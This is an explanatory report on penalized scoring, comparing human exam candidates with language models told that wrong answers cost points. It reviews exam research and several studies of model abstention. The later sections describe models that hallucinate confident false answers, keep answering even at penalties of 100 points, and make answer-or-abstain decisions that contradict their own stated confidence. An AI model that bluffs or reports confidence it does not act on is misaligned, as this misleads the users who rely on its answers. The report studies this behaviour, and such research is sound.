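# How language models differ from human test-takers when wrong answers are penalized

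## What is penalized scoring, and why are models compared with exam candidates?

Penalized scoring deducts points for wrong answers but not for missing ones. Examiners have used versions of it for about a century, mostly on multiple-choice tests, so that candidates gain nothing by guessing at random. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted the idea for a related problem. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often answer questions they have no basis for answering, and these answers read as fluently as correct ones. Such plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

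Four researchers, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech when they began the work, compared language models with exam candidates in two papers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likened models to students who bluff on a hard question. The journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 (DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w). The researchers claim that models guess because the tests reward guessing. Their remedy, taken from exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

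### The rule and its threshold

A correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the error penalty. Abstention means declining to answer, either by leaving a blank or by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions answered.

Suppose the test-taker's best answer has probability p of being correct. The expected score from answering is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,\lambda=(1+\lambda)\,p-\lambda ,$$

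while abstaining brings 0 for certain. So answering pays exactly when

$$p>t=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Call t the answering threshold. With λ = 3 it is 3/4, so a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure. Someone who is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering at λ = 3, but would gain 0.2 points at λ = 1, where the threshold is one half. At λ = 0 the threshold is zero and any answer will do. An examiner can also work backwards from the confidence she wants, since λ = t/(1−t). (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 next to a threshold of 0.75. That is a slip: its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* article.)

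The expected score from answering can also be written as (1+λ)(p−t). Answering when p is five percentage points below the threshold t loses an average of 0.2 points at λ = 3 and 0.5 points at λ = 9. People and models that slightly overestimate their chance of being right therefore lose more points when the penalty is high.

Exams have mostly used a far smaller λ, chosen for a different purpose. On a question with k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k. To make that guess worth nothing on average, the examiner needs

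$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k}\,\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a point. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023), which found 21 scoring methods in 258 sources, traces this one to Holzinger in 1924. Putting λ = 1/(k−1) into the threshold formula gives t = 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess. A candidate who can rule out one of the five options is therefore above the threshold, and expects to gain 1/4 − 3/16 = 1/16 of a point by guessing among the rest. The classical penalty thus removes the expected gain from blind guessing but not from informed guessing. A penalty of 3 is much harsher, though it too has a precedent. In 1923 Wood described "right minus three wrong" for two-option questions, a rule under which a blind guesser would expect to lose a whole point per question.

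The exam literature does not uniformly support penalizing wrong answers. Kanzow and colleagues report an old complaint that the correction for guessing treats every candidate as either knowing the answer or guessing blindly, when most know something in between. According to *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, the usual deduction lets an examiner identify full knowledge, a misconception or no knowledge, but not partial knowledge. Kanzow and colleagues recommend plain right-or-wrong marking, with a pass mark that allows for lucky guesses.

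If everyone answers every question, deducting points for wrong answers doesn't change anyone's rank. With R correct answers out of N and a deduction of λ for each wrong one, the score is R − λ(N−R) = (1+λ)R − λN, which rises with R however large the deduction is. Penalized scoring can therefore reorder test-takers only when some of them leave questions unanswered.

### Charging for errors or paying for blanks

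An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention, and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score is then p for answering and t for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score when p > t, which is the same condition as before.

The two rules agree because one is a rescaling of the other. Converting each score s under the abstention reward to (s−t)/(1−t) keeps a correct answer at 1, changes an abstention from t to 0, and changes a wrong answer from 0 to −t/(1−t), which is −λ. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant cannot change which of two options has the higher expected score, so a test-taker who maximizes expected score makes the same decision on every question under both rules. Two exam scoring rules, Holzinger's deduction of 1/(k−1) for errors and the credit of 1/k for blanks that Lindquist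 described in 1951, are related in the same way.

The two rules are equivalent only for test-takers who try to maximize their score. A candidate who hates losing marks may feel differently about each rule, and when the rule is stated in a model's prompt, the wording differs. Kalai and colleagues used the abstention reward (for example, "75% credit for abstaining") in their experiments because they found its incentives simpler to understand, and a small check with error penalties suggested similar performance.

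### How a model is trained and tested

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to compute probabilities for the next word from a prompt. Word by word, these determine the probabilities of whole replies, and the program draws its reply according to those probabilities. A model viewed only as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

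In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, developers adjust the parameters until the predicted next words fit an enormous body of text that nobody has labeled true or false. A pretrained model seldom makes spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns, but birthdays don't follow a pattern it could learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning such facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph. In a stylized setting, Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower bound: if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. This holds even when the text contains no errors.

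Post-training is the training developers do after pretraining to try to make the model useful and truthful. A common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training program samples the model's answers to questions whose solutions a computer can check, scores each answer, and adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more probable. Nobody has to explain the scoring to the model, because the scores act directly on the probabilities.

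Testing looks more like an exam. Developers run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a grader, and publish the average score, often on a public leaderboard. The model's parameters don't change during testing.

Penalized scoring can be used as a test score, to rank existing models, or as a training reward, to change a model. The training version is usually called a ternary reward because it assigns one value each to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The exam comparison tends to blur these two uses. The written proposal concerns tests, but in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala recommends that post-training itself penalize errors more than "I don't know".

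### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guesses

Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, which is penalized scoring with λ = 0. Guessing can then never score worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues state the slightly stronger result that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. This is because abstaining always earns 0, while at least one of the finitely many plausible responses must be correct. The test-taker must therefore give some response a positive probability of being correct, and that response has an expected score above 0.

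It doesn't matter how small that probability is. A made-up birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guessed would score about three points and give about 997 false birthdays. It would still rank above a model that admitted each time that it didn't know, which would score zero.

Real models show the same tradeoff. OpenAI published results for two of its models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last three show penalized scores calculated from them afterward.

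| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Score at λ = 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score at λ = 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead of the other model, but it gives nearly three times as many false answers. It answers 99% of the questions, compared with 48% for the other model, and about 24% of its answers are right, compared with 46%. Any penalty above roughly 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of one point (λ = 1), both models score below 0, which is what a program that answers nothing would get.

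Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer containing a falsehood. The researchers add that people learn the value of admitting ignorance outside school, while models are "always in exam mode", in the words of the *Nature* article.

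That last step deserves some caution. Grading a finished model doesn't change its parameters, and OpenAI grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations influence models through developers, who choose data, architectures and training methods with scores in mind. This is plausible, and Kalai and colleagues say scores are "effectively optimized" in this way throughout development. But their evidence is a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, neither of which measures how much less a model would guess if its developers had optimized for a different score. Vempala makes a more direct claim, that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors. Where the training reward itself does this, it encourages guessing even if developers pay no attention to benchmark scores.

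### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy is to penalize errors and state the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues describe penalizing errors as a classic approach, and in the preprint they list exams that use or have used it, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. They call writing the rule into the prompt an open rubric; this report calls it a stated rule. Each question is followed by a sentence instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, along with the penalty for a mistake and the score of 0 for "I don't know".

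The prompt states λ because no single value suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about the load an elevator can carry may do a great deal. If a benchmark's designers choose λ without stating it, a model suited to one penalty will appear to guess too much or too little under another, and developers will reasonably dispute the choice. When the prompt states λ, the same model can in principle do best at every value by guessing freely at λ = 0 and abstaining more at λ = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Ordinary calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. Behavioral calibration requires only that the model answer or abstain appropriately as the threshold changes, so it doesn't need to state its confidence.

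They also want the main benchmarks changed, because a separate hallucination test would be outnumbered by the many that still reward guessing. In their own trial, four leading models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, and a technique for catching false answers improved scores, although it had done worse when measured by plain accuracy. They acknowledge that users hardly ever put a confidence threshold in a question, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use.

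### What the exam comparison assumes

The threshold formula describes an idealized test-taker. Human candidates only approximate it, and whether models do is an empirical question.

Test-takers know the penalty rule because it is printed on the front of the exam paper. A model has only its prompt and what it learned in training, so it can't respond to a penalty that the grader applies afterwards without mentioning it in the prompt.

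The test-taker can also estimate p. If it overrates its chances by ten percentage points, then at λ = 3 it will answer whenever the true probability exceeds 65%, and an answer at 65% loses 0.4 points on average. Even with a good estimate, the test-taker still has to compare it with t and act on the result. These steps feel like a single judgement to a human candidate, but they may be separate in a model. The confidence a model states when asked (its confidence report) need not determine whether it answers.

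The derivation assumes that the test-taker cares only about expected score and has no risk preference, meaning no consistent tendency to accept or avoid gambles of equal expected value. A nervous candidate violates this assumption by leaving questions blank when answering would have raised their expected score. It isn't obvious what caring about the score would mean for a model, beyond producing replies that score well.

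The formula also treats each question separately, which is correct when the total is a plain sum. It fails for a candidate one mark short of a pass with one question left, who should guess almost regardless of the penalty. Models may fit this assumption better than people do, at least in tests where each question is asked in a fresh conversation with no running total.

Finally, a candidate may prepare differently for an exam with deductions, but the marking itself does not change what she knows or how readily she answers. Scoring a model on a test also leaves it unchanged, but a training reward shifts the probabilities of its replies with each round of scoring. Both p and the model's readiness to answer questions outside the training can therefore change while the penalty is being applied.

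## How do people decide whether to answer when wrong answers cost marks?

An exam candidate decides separately for each question whether to mark one option or leave a blank. She relies on what she has already learned, and may remember or work out more during the exam, but she isn't told which of her answers were right until the marks come back.

The choice to answer or skip a question also has consequences for the test-taker. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam that Dutch medical students took four times a year. It had 200 questions, with marks deducted for wrong answers and an "I don't know" option worth zero. The medical schools combined the year's four results into one grade of fail, pass or good.

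Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, print a question of this kind. Where does a shunt usually carry the fluid from the brain of a patient with hydrocephalus: to the venous system, the thoracic duct, the peritoneal cavity or the spinal cord? With four options, a wrong answer costs 1/3 of a mark. Suppose a student is sure that it isn't the spinal cord but can't choose among the other three. If she picks one of them, her expected gain is

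$$\frac{1}{3}-\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{9}$$

of a mark. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, works through the case of a candidate in this position on 15 questions. She can expect 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which leaves her 1⅔ marks better off than 15 blanks would. If she could rule out two options each time, every guess would be worth 1/3 of a mark and the fifteen together would bring 5 marks.

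These are averages, and individual results vary widely. She needs at least four right answers to gain marks from the first set of 15 guesses, and someone choosing at random among three options gets three or fewer about 21% of the time. So roughly one in five candidates who follow the best strategy will score lower than if they had left all 15 blank.

She also doesn't have to be certain that the option she strikes out is wrong. If it has probability q of being the right answer, a guess among the other three succeeds with probability (1−q)/3. That is above the break-even point of 1/4 whenever q is below 1/4, so crossing out an option helps as long as she does it better than at random. If q is 10%, the guess still gains her about 0.07 of a mark on average.

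Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that, under the classical penalty, answering is never worse than omitting for a candidate who maximizes expected score. This is because her probabilities for the k options add up to 1, so at least one option has a probability of 1/k or more, and answering breaks even at 1/k.

This limits what we can learn from exams about harsher penalties. At λ = 3, a candidate with good judgement leaves many blanks because she is often less than 75% sure. Under the classical penalty she never needs to leave any, and a blank is at best neutral and may be a small mistake, unless she is misinformed about the question. Evidence from exams is therefore mostly about excessive caution, and much less about how well people would follow a high confidence threshold.

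### Do candidates leave blank only what they don't know?

Candidates usually answer nearly every question when there is no penalty for wrong answers, according to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study of Portuguese medical students. They start to leave blanks when a penalty is introduced, but it is harder to find out what those blanks mean.

In 1975, Frederic Lord, a specialist in educational measurement, offered a justification for the penalty that assumed candidates omit only the questions on which they would otherwise guess at random. Researchers can test this assumption by having candidates answer the questions they omitted. If it holds, candidates should get about 25% of those questions right when each has four options.

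Frary summarizes the main attempts to measure how well candidates would do on questions they omit, and the findings disagree. Cross and Frary (1977) tested the same candidates under instructions with and without a penalty. The candidates did better than chance on questions they had omitted under the penalty, and their gains were related to their personalities. Rowley and Traub (1977) presented data suggesting that candidates beat chance even on questions about which they believed themselves totally ignorant. But Angoff and Schrader (1984), who used large samples and gave different instructions to equivalent groups, saw no reason to believe that candidates would beat chance on the questions they left blank. Two years later, Albanese reanalyzed their data and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. He also discussed their use of volunteers and the possibility that one condition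 had contaminated the other.

When the same group is tested with and without a penalty, researchers know exactly which questions each person omitted, but seeing those questions a second time may itself improve people's answers. With separate groups, nobody sees the questions twice, but researchers must infer which ones the people without a penalty would have omitted.

Misinformation can also make it wrong to read a chance-level result as ignorance. A candidate who has wrongly ruled out the correct option will certainly lose marks if she guesses among the rest. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (Koball, 1988) investigated whether such misinformation could offset the effect of inappropriate omissions. If it does, candidates leave some questions blank despite partial knowledge and others while holding false beliefs, and their average accuracy on these questions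 is near 25% even though few of the blanks reflect a plain absence of knowledge.

Candidates who would have done better than chance on the questions they skipped may still lose few marks by skipping them. A candidate who would have got 30% of her omitted four-option questions right gives up about 0.07 of a mark on each, or 1.3 marks over twenty questions. Candidates also leave some questions blank because they run out of time. Frary points out that a penalty can contribute to this by slowing candidates who agonize over whether they know enough to answer.

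A change to the Dutch exam gave researchers a much larger sample. In 2022 the medical schools moved to a computerized test that chooses each question based on the student's previous answers and has no "I don't know" option. Van Wijk and colleagues compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both the old and new versions.

Suppose two students each have a penalized score of 60 on 200 four-option questions. The cautious one has 70 right, 30 wrong and 100 blank, and the bolder one has 90 right, 90 wrong and 20 blank. If the cautious student knew nothing about 80 of the questions she left blank, guessing on them would give her about 20 more correct answers, for a total of 90, the same as the bolder student. So if students left blank only questions they knew nothing about, the number of blanks should not predict how students with equal penalized scores do on a test without blanks.

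In the Dutch data, among first-year students with the same penalized score, leaving one standard deviation more questions blank was associated with a later score about 0.47 standard deviations higher. This difference shrank steadily across the year groups, to 0.22 in the fifth year. The most likely explanation is that the cautious students, especially the junior ones, had skipped questions they knew something about.

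Another explanation is possible, because nobody assigned these students to be cautious, and those who admit uncertainty may also study harder between tests. The five year groups contained different students, so the decline doesn't show that individuals got better at deciding when to leave a question blank. When van Wijk and colleagues sorted students into clusters, the effect varied a good deal between clusters and reversed in the fifth year.

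### Why candidates omit too much

People's decisions depend partly on what examiners have told them. For years the usual instruction was not to guess if unsure. Frederick Davis, another measurement specialist, objected in 1967 that candidates who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able candidates who followed it. He proposed telling candidates to answer if they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to skip a question only if they would be guessing wildly among all the choices.

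Better instructions haven't removed the problem. Frary reports that surveys have confirmed that candidates mistakenly believe random guessing is likely to lower their scores. A candidate can therefore understand how many marks are deducted for an error and still choose the wrong strategy.

Others understand the strategy but dislike the gamble. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. People tend to be cautious when choosing between gains and more willing to gamble when doing so might spare them a loss.

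Suppose losing a mark feels a times as bad as gaining one feels good. For the student with three options left, a guess feels worth 1/3 − (2/9)a, which is positive only if a is below 1.5. With two options left, it feels worth 1/2 − a/6, which is positive until a reaches 3. A candidate who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will therefore answer when two options are left but not when three are. Even if she understands the odds, she gives up a ninth of a mark on average each time she leaves a three-option question blank.

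Burgos (2004), in *Guessing and gambling*, describes these forgone marks as a premium that the usual penalty imposes on risk-averse candidates. He used prospect theory to calculate a different rule, under which a typical candidate would benefit from answering with partial knowledge. But that rule still doesn't suit candidates who are bolder or more timid than the typical one. Budescu and Bar-Hillel went further and recommended counting right answers without a penalty, because they found it very hard to write adequate instructions for people who aren't fully rational or who want something other than the highest expected score.

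Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues note the argument that knowledge is useful only if a student is willing to use it. On that view, an exam that forces everyone to answer fails to measure this willingness, which matters in a future doctor. But an examiner can't tell from a penalized score whether a student knows less than others or knows as much but trusts herself less, which is a drawback whichever of the two the examiner wants to identify.

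### Equivalent rules, different behavior

Giving a matching reward for blanks instead of deducting marks for errors leaves a score-maximizer's incentives unchanged. For the student deciding about the shunt, that reward would be 1/4 of a mark, and she could then lose no marks whatever she did.

In 1969, Traub, Hambleton and Singh gave a vocabulary test in which they promised some candidates a reward for omitting questions and threatened others with a penalty for errors. The two groups behaved differently. Prospect theory doesn't clearly predict which group should leave more blanks, because a blank avoids a possible loss under the threat and secures a certain gain under the promise. Both appeal to a cautious person, and which appeals more depends on how strongly she prefers avoiding losses and how strongly she prefers certain gains.

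The prediction is clearer when one scoring rule can only add points and the other can only take them away. Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Budescu (2003), in *Decision making under internal uncertainty*, compared two such rules on a general-knowledge test with 34 solvable questions and 6 unsolvable ones. Answering every question was the best strategy under both rules, whatever a participant knew, but people answered more readily when they could only lose points, as one would expect if they gamble to avoid a loss.

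In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002) described hypothetical tests to participants and asked how certain they would need to be before answering a question. Someone maximizing expected score would work this out from the points alone, but the participants' answers changed with the framing, in the direction that prospect theory predicts. What people say they would do on a hypothetical test is weak evidence for what they do in a real exam, but the last of the three experiments used a task closer to a real test and replicated the result.

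If a model abstains more under one wording of a scoring rule than under an equivalent one, that alone does not distinguish it from people.

### How stable is a person's attitude to risk?

Whether people answer in penalized exams clearly depends partly on how willing they are to guess. In the 1960s, Malcolm Slakter treated this willingness as a fixed characteristic that a candidate brings to every exam. He measured it with nonsense questions that have no right answer, so that any answer is a gamble. Van Wijk and colleagues cite a finding by Ravesloot and co-workers that use of the "I don't know" option accounted for 8% of the variance in penalized scores.

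The tendency may not extend far beyond exams. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) asked American undergraduates how likely they were to take various risks in five areas of life: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social situations. Few were consistently bold or cautious across all five, so a student who takes physical risks in recreation may still be unwilling to risk a third of a mark on an exam.

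The broadest evidence comes from *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), in which 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about how people see themselves, and others measured real habits such as smoking and gambling. In the behavioral tasks, people made risky choices, mostly for money, such as choosing between lotteries. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

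| | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind | Average correlation with the same measure six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Frequency of risky habits | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single statistical score for what the measures have in common. It was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions. This is good evidence that self-described risk preference is a lasting trait, but the factor accounted for little or none of the variation in the behavioral tasks. When the researchers ranked participants from most to least daring on each task, the rankings agreed barely better than random orderings would have.

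None of the 39 measures was an exam, so we have to judge which row of the table applies to a candidate. A penalized question is most like the behavioral tasks, since the payoffs are explicit and the person must choose rather than describe herself. Those tasks are the least stable measures. Some of the instability is noise in short tasks, and a 200-question exam should average part of it away. Averaging has limits, though, because when Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, it was hardly more stable over six months than the separate tasks.

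The correlations also measure only how people compare with one another. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount between sessions, the retest correlation would not change, so a high correlation doesn't mean that a person would set the same threshold both times. For a comparison with models, it is realistic to assume that a person's description of her own attitude to risk will probably be much the same six months later, but that her choices in one kind of gamble are a poor guide to her choices in another.

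## Do models change what they answer when told the penalty?

Exam candidates leave more questions blank when wrong answers lose marks, and often leave too many. Researchers have tested trained models by stating a penalty or a threshold in the prompt and counting abstentions. Some models still answered almost every question when the penalty was 100 points. A few of the strongest abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Small open models reacted much more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold in it.

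### Heavy penalties, few abstentions

The starkest result comes from *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), which tested 11 frontier models, the most capable of their time, on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The researchers told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed it to abstain and asked it to maximize its expected score. The penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt had none. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and answered wrongly more than 10% of the time. Neither rate changed much between penalties of 1 and 100 points.

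Suppose a model answers every question and gets 90% right. At a penalty of λ = 100 it averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while abstaining would score 0. At λ = 5 it averages +0.4, and if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can't do better than answering everything. So on an easy set of questions, never abstaining is a clear mistake only at the higher penalties. It is harder to justify an abstention rate that stays flat across the whole range. At λ = 100 a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, so a model that followed this rule and still answered nearly everything would have to be that sure of nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

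Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none. But they tested finished models, so their results can't confirm that training is the cause. They found no special advantage for models built to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked the models to report their confidence, so that their decisions to answer or abstain could be compared with it. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on GSM8K, on the hardest part of GPQA, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The models abstained at nearly the same rate across penalties. Their reported confidence hardly changed either, as it should, since the chance of being right doesn't depend on the penalty for being wrong.

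The table gives averages for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure.

| | Stated confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Decisions that fit the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 47 points | 12% |
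| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 50 points | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 82 points | 49% |

GPT-5-nano reported about a 50% chance of being right but mostly answered anyway, so four out of five of its decisions contradicted its reported confidence. Qwen3-Next-Think looks more consistent, largely because its reported confidence was so high that it often justified answering. That confidence was also much too high, and following it more closely would still have left the model with a poor score. When the researchers used the reported confidence and the threshold to decide when each model should answer, all ten models' scores on this benchmark improved but stayed below zero.

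Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, but it made almost no difference. They acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not capture whatever estimate it uses to decide, so the model could be consistent in a way that can't be seen from its stated confidence.

### Frontier models that do respond

Kalai and colleagues got a different result in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold went up.

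The models also scored higher at λ = 1 when the prompt stated the rule. The first column below gives their scores when the graders applied that penalty without mentioning it in the prompt.

| | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 1, stated | λ = 3, stated | λ = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
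| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At the two higher penalties, every model did worse than if it had abstained every time. Fairly ordinary behavior could produce the losses at λ = 9. A model that answered half the questions and got 70% of those right would average 0.35 − 9 × 0.15 = −1.0 per question. It would still be answering too often, because at this penalty it gains points overall only if more than 90% of its answers are right.

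Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to strong overconfidence. They may be right, but a model with accurate confidence estimates would also lose points if it answered when it was less than 90% confident. They didn't ask the models to report their confidence, so their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Models have less trouble following the opposite instruction, never to abstain, which the prompt gave at λ = 0. GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues tested separately, declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained no rule and 1.5% at λ = 0. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%.

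These figures allow a rough comparison with the exam experiments in which people went back to questions they had left blank. If GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Its abstentions were therefore fairly well chosen, at least for a penalty of 1, whereas some human candidates skip questions on which a guess would have gained them marks. GPT-5-mini could also switch to guessing when told to, but "never abstain" is easier to follow than "abstain below 75%" because a model doesn't have to estimate its confidence or compare it with a threshold.

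### One added line outweighs the threshold

In both kinds of test, researchers changed the threshold and measured the abstention rate. But stating the rule in the prompt also informs the model that it may abstain, and a model might respond to that alone. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate this effect from that of the threshold.

Moon tested 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The models came from four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), with versions of each saved at three stages of post-training. Moon stated the rule as an abstention reward of t, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Moon ran 500 of the questions both with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

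| Abstention rate | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small versions, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 small versions, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B), without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B, without the line | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% |
| OLMo 2 32B, with the line | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

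At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention in the 12 small versions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it.

A model already abstaining on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but abstention also didn't rise in the runs without the line, where there was plenty of room. Four other models, including Phi-4, abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 points.

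Other changes of wording also had large effects. Moon stated the 0.75 threshold in several ways that should lead a score-maximizer to the same decisions. The small models abstained on 35% of questions when the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" below 75% confidence and listed the points for each outcome. They abstained on 10% when told to answer only if more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain. When the prompt gave no threshold and only permitted them to say "I don't know", they abstained on 55%.

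Averages can hide contradictory decisions on the same question, so Moon also looked for those. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, its estimate must be below 50%, and it should also decline that question at 75%. Without the extra line, the small models broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may not be failures to follow the rule, because stating a different threshold might change the model's estimate, and some decisions may be unstable.

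With the line in place, such contradictions nearly disappeared. A model that gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right could abstain on nearly every question and still technically follow the rule at every threshold. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions in this way, and its best guesses on them were right 32% of the time. Its estimates, if it was using any, were too low for many of those questions.

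A model's score can be as misleading as its abstention rate. OLMo 2 32B averaged +0.33 points per question at λ = 3, well above the zero it would have earned by always abstaining, even though it abstained slightly less there than at a threshold of 0.5. Its usual rate of abstention happened to suit a penalty of 3. Moon also gave the released OLMo 3 7B the first 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. It answered 24 of them, all incorrectly, for a score of −0.36. GPT-5 had a similar score of −0.31 at the same penalty in the test by Kalai and colleagues, which used more questions and a different grader, but it must have answered many questions correctly to get that score.

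### Where following the rule breaks down

A model can lose points under a stated penalty because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. It may also have an estimate but not use it when deciding whether to answer, or use it without comparing it with the threshold set by the penalty. These failures can all produce the same negative score, but they need different remedies.

The quality of a model's confidence estimate depends on how researchers ask for it. In Moon's tests, the released Tulu 3 reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of its answers, so a confidence threshold could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Moon also showed each model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "True". This probability was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one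 75% of the time in Tulu 3 and 81% of the time in OLMo 3, so both models contained some information about which answers were right. Moon still had to recalibrate the raw numbers on questions with known answers before using them as probabilities of being correct.

The best evidence that a model's confidence influences whether it answers or abstains comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. In the first round, the models had to pick an option, and the researchers used the probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence. In the second round, they added abstention as a fifth option and told the models it was "better to be safe than sorry". Confidence in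 the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternatives the researchers considered.

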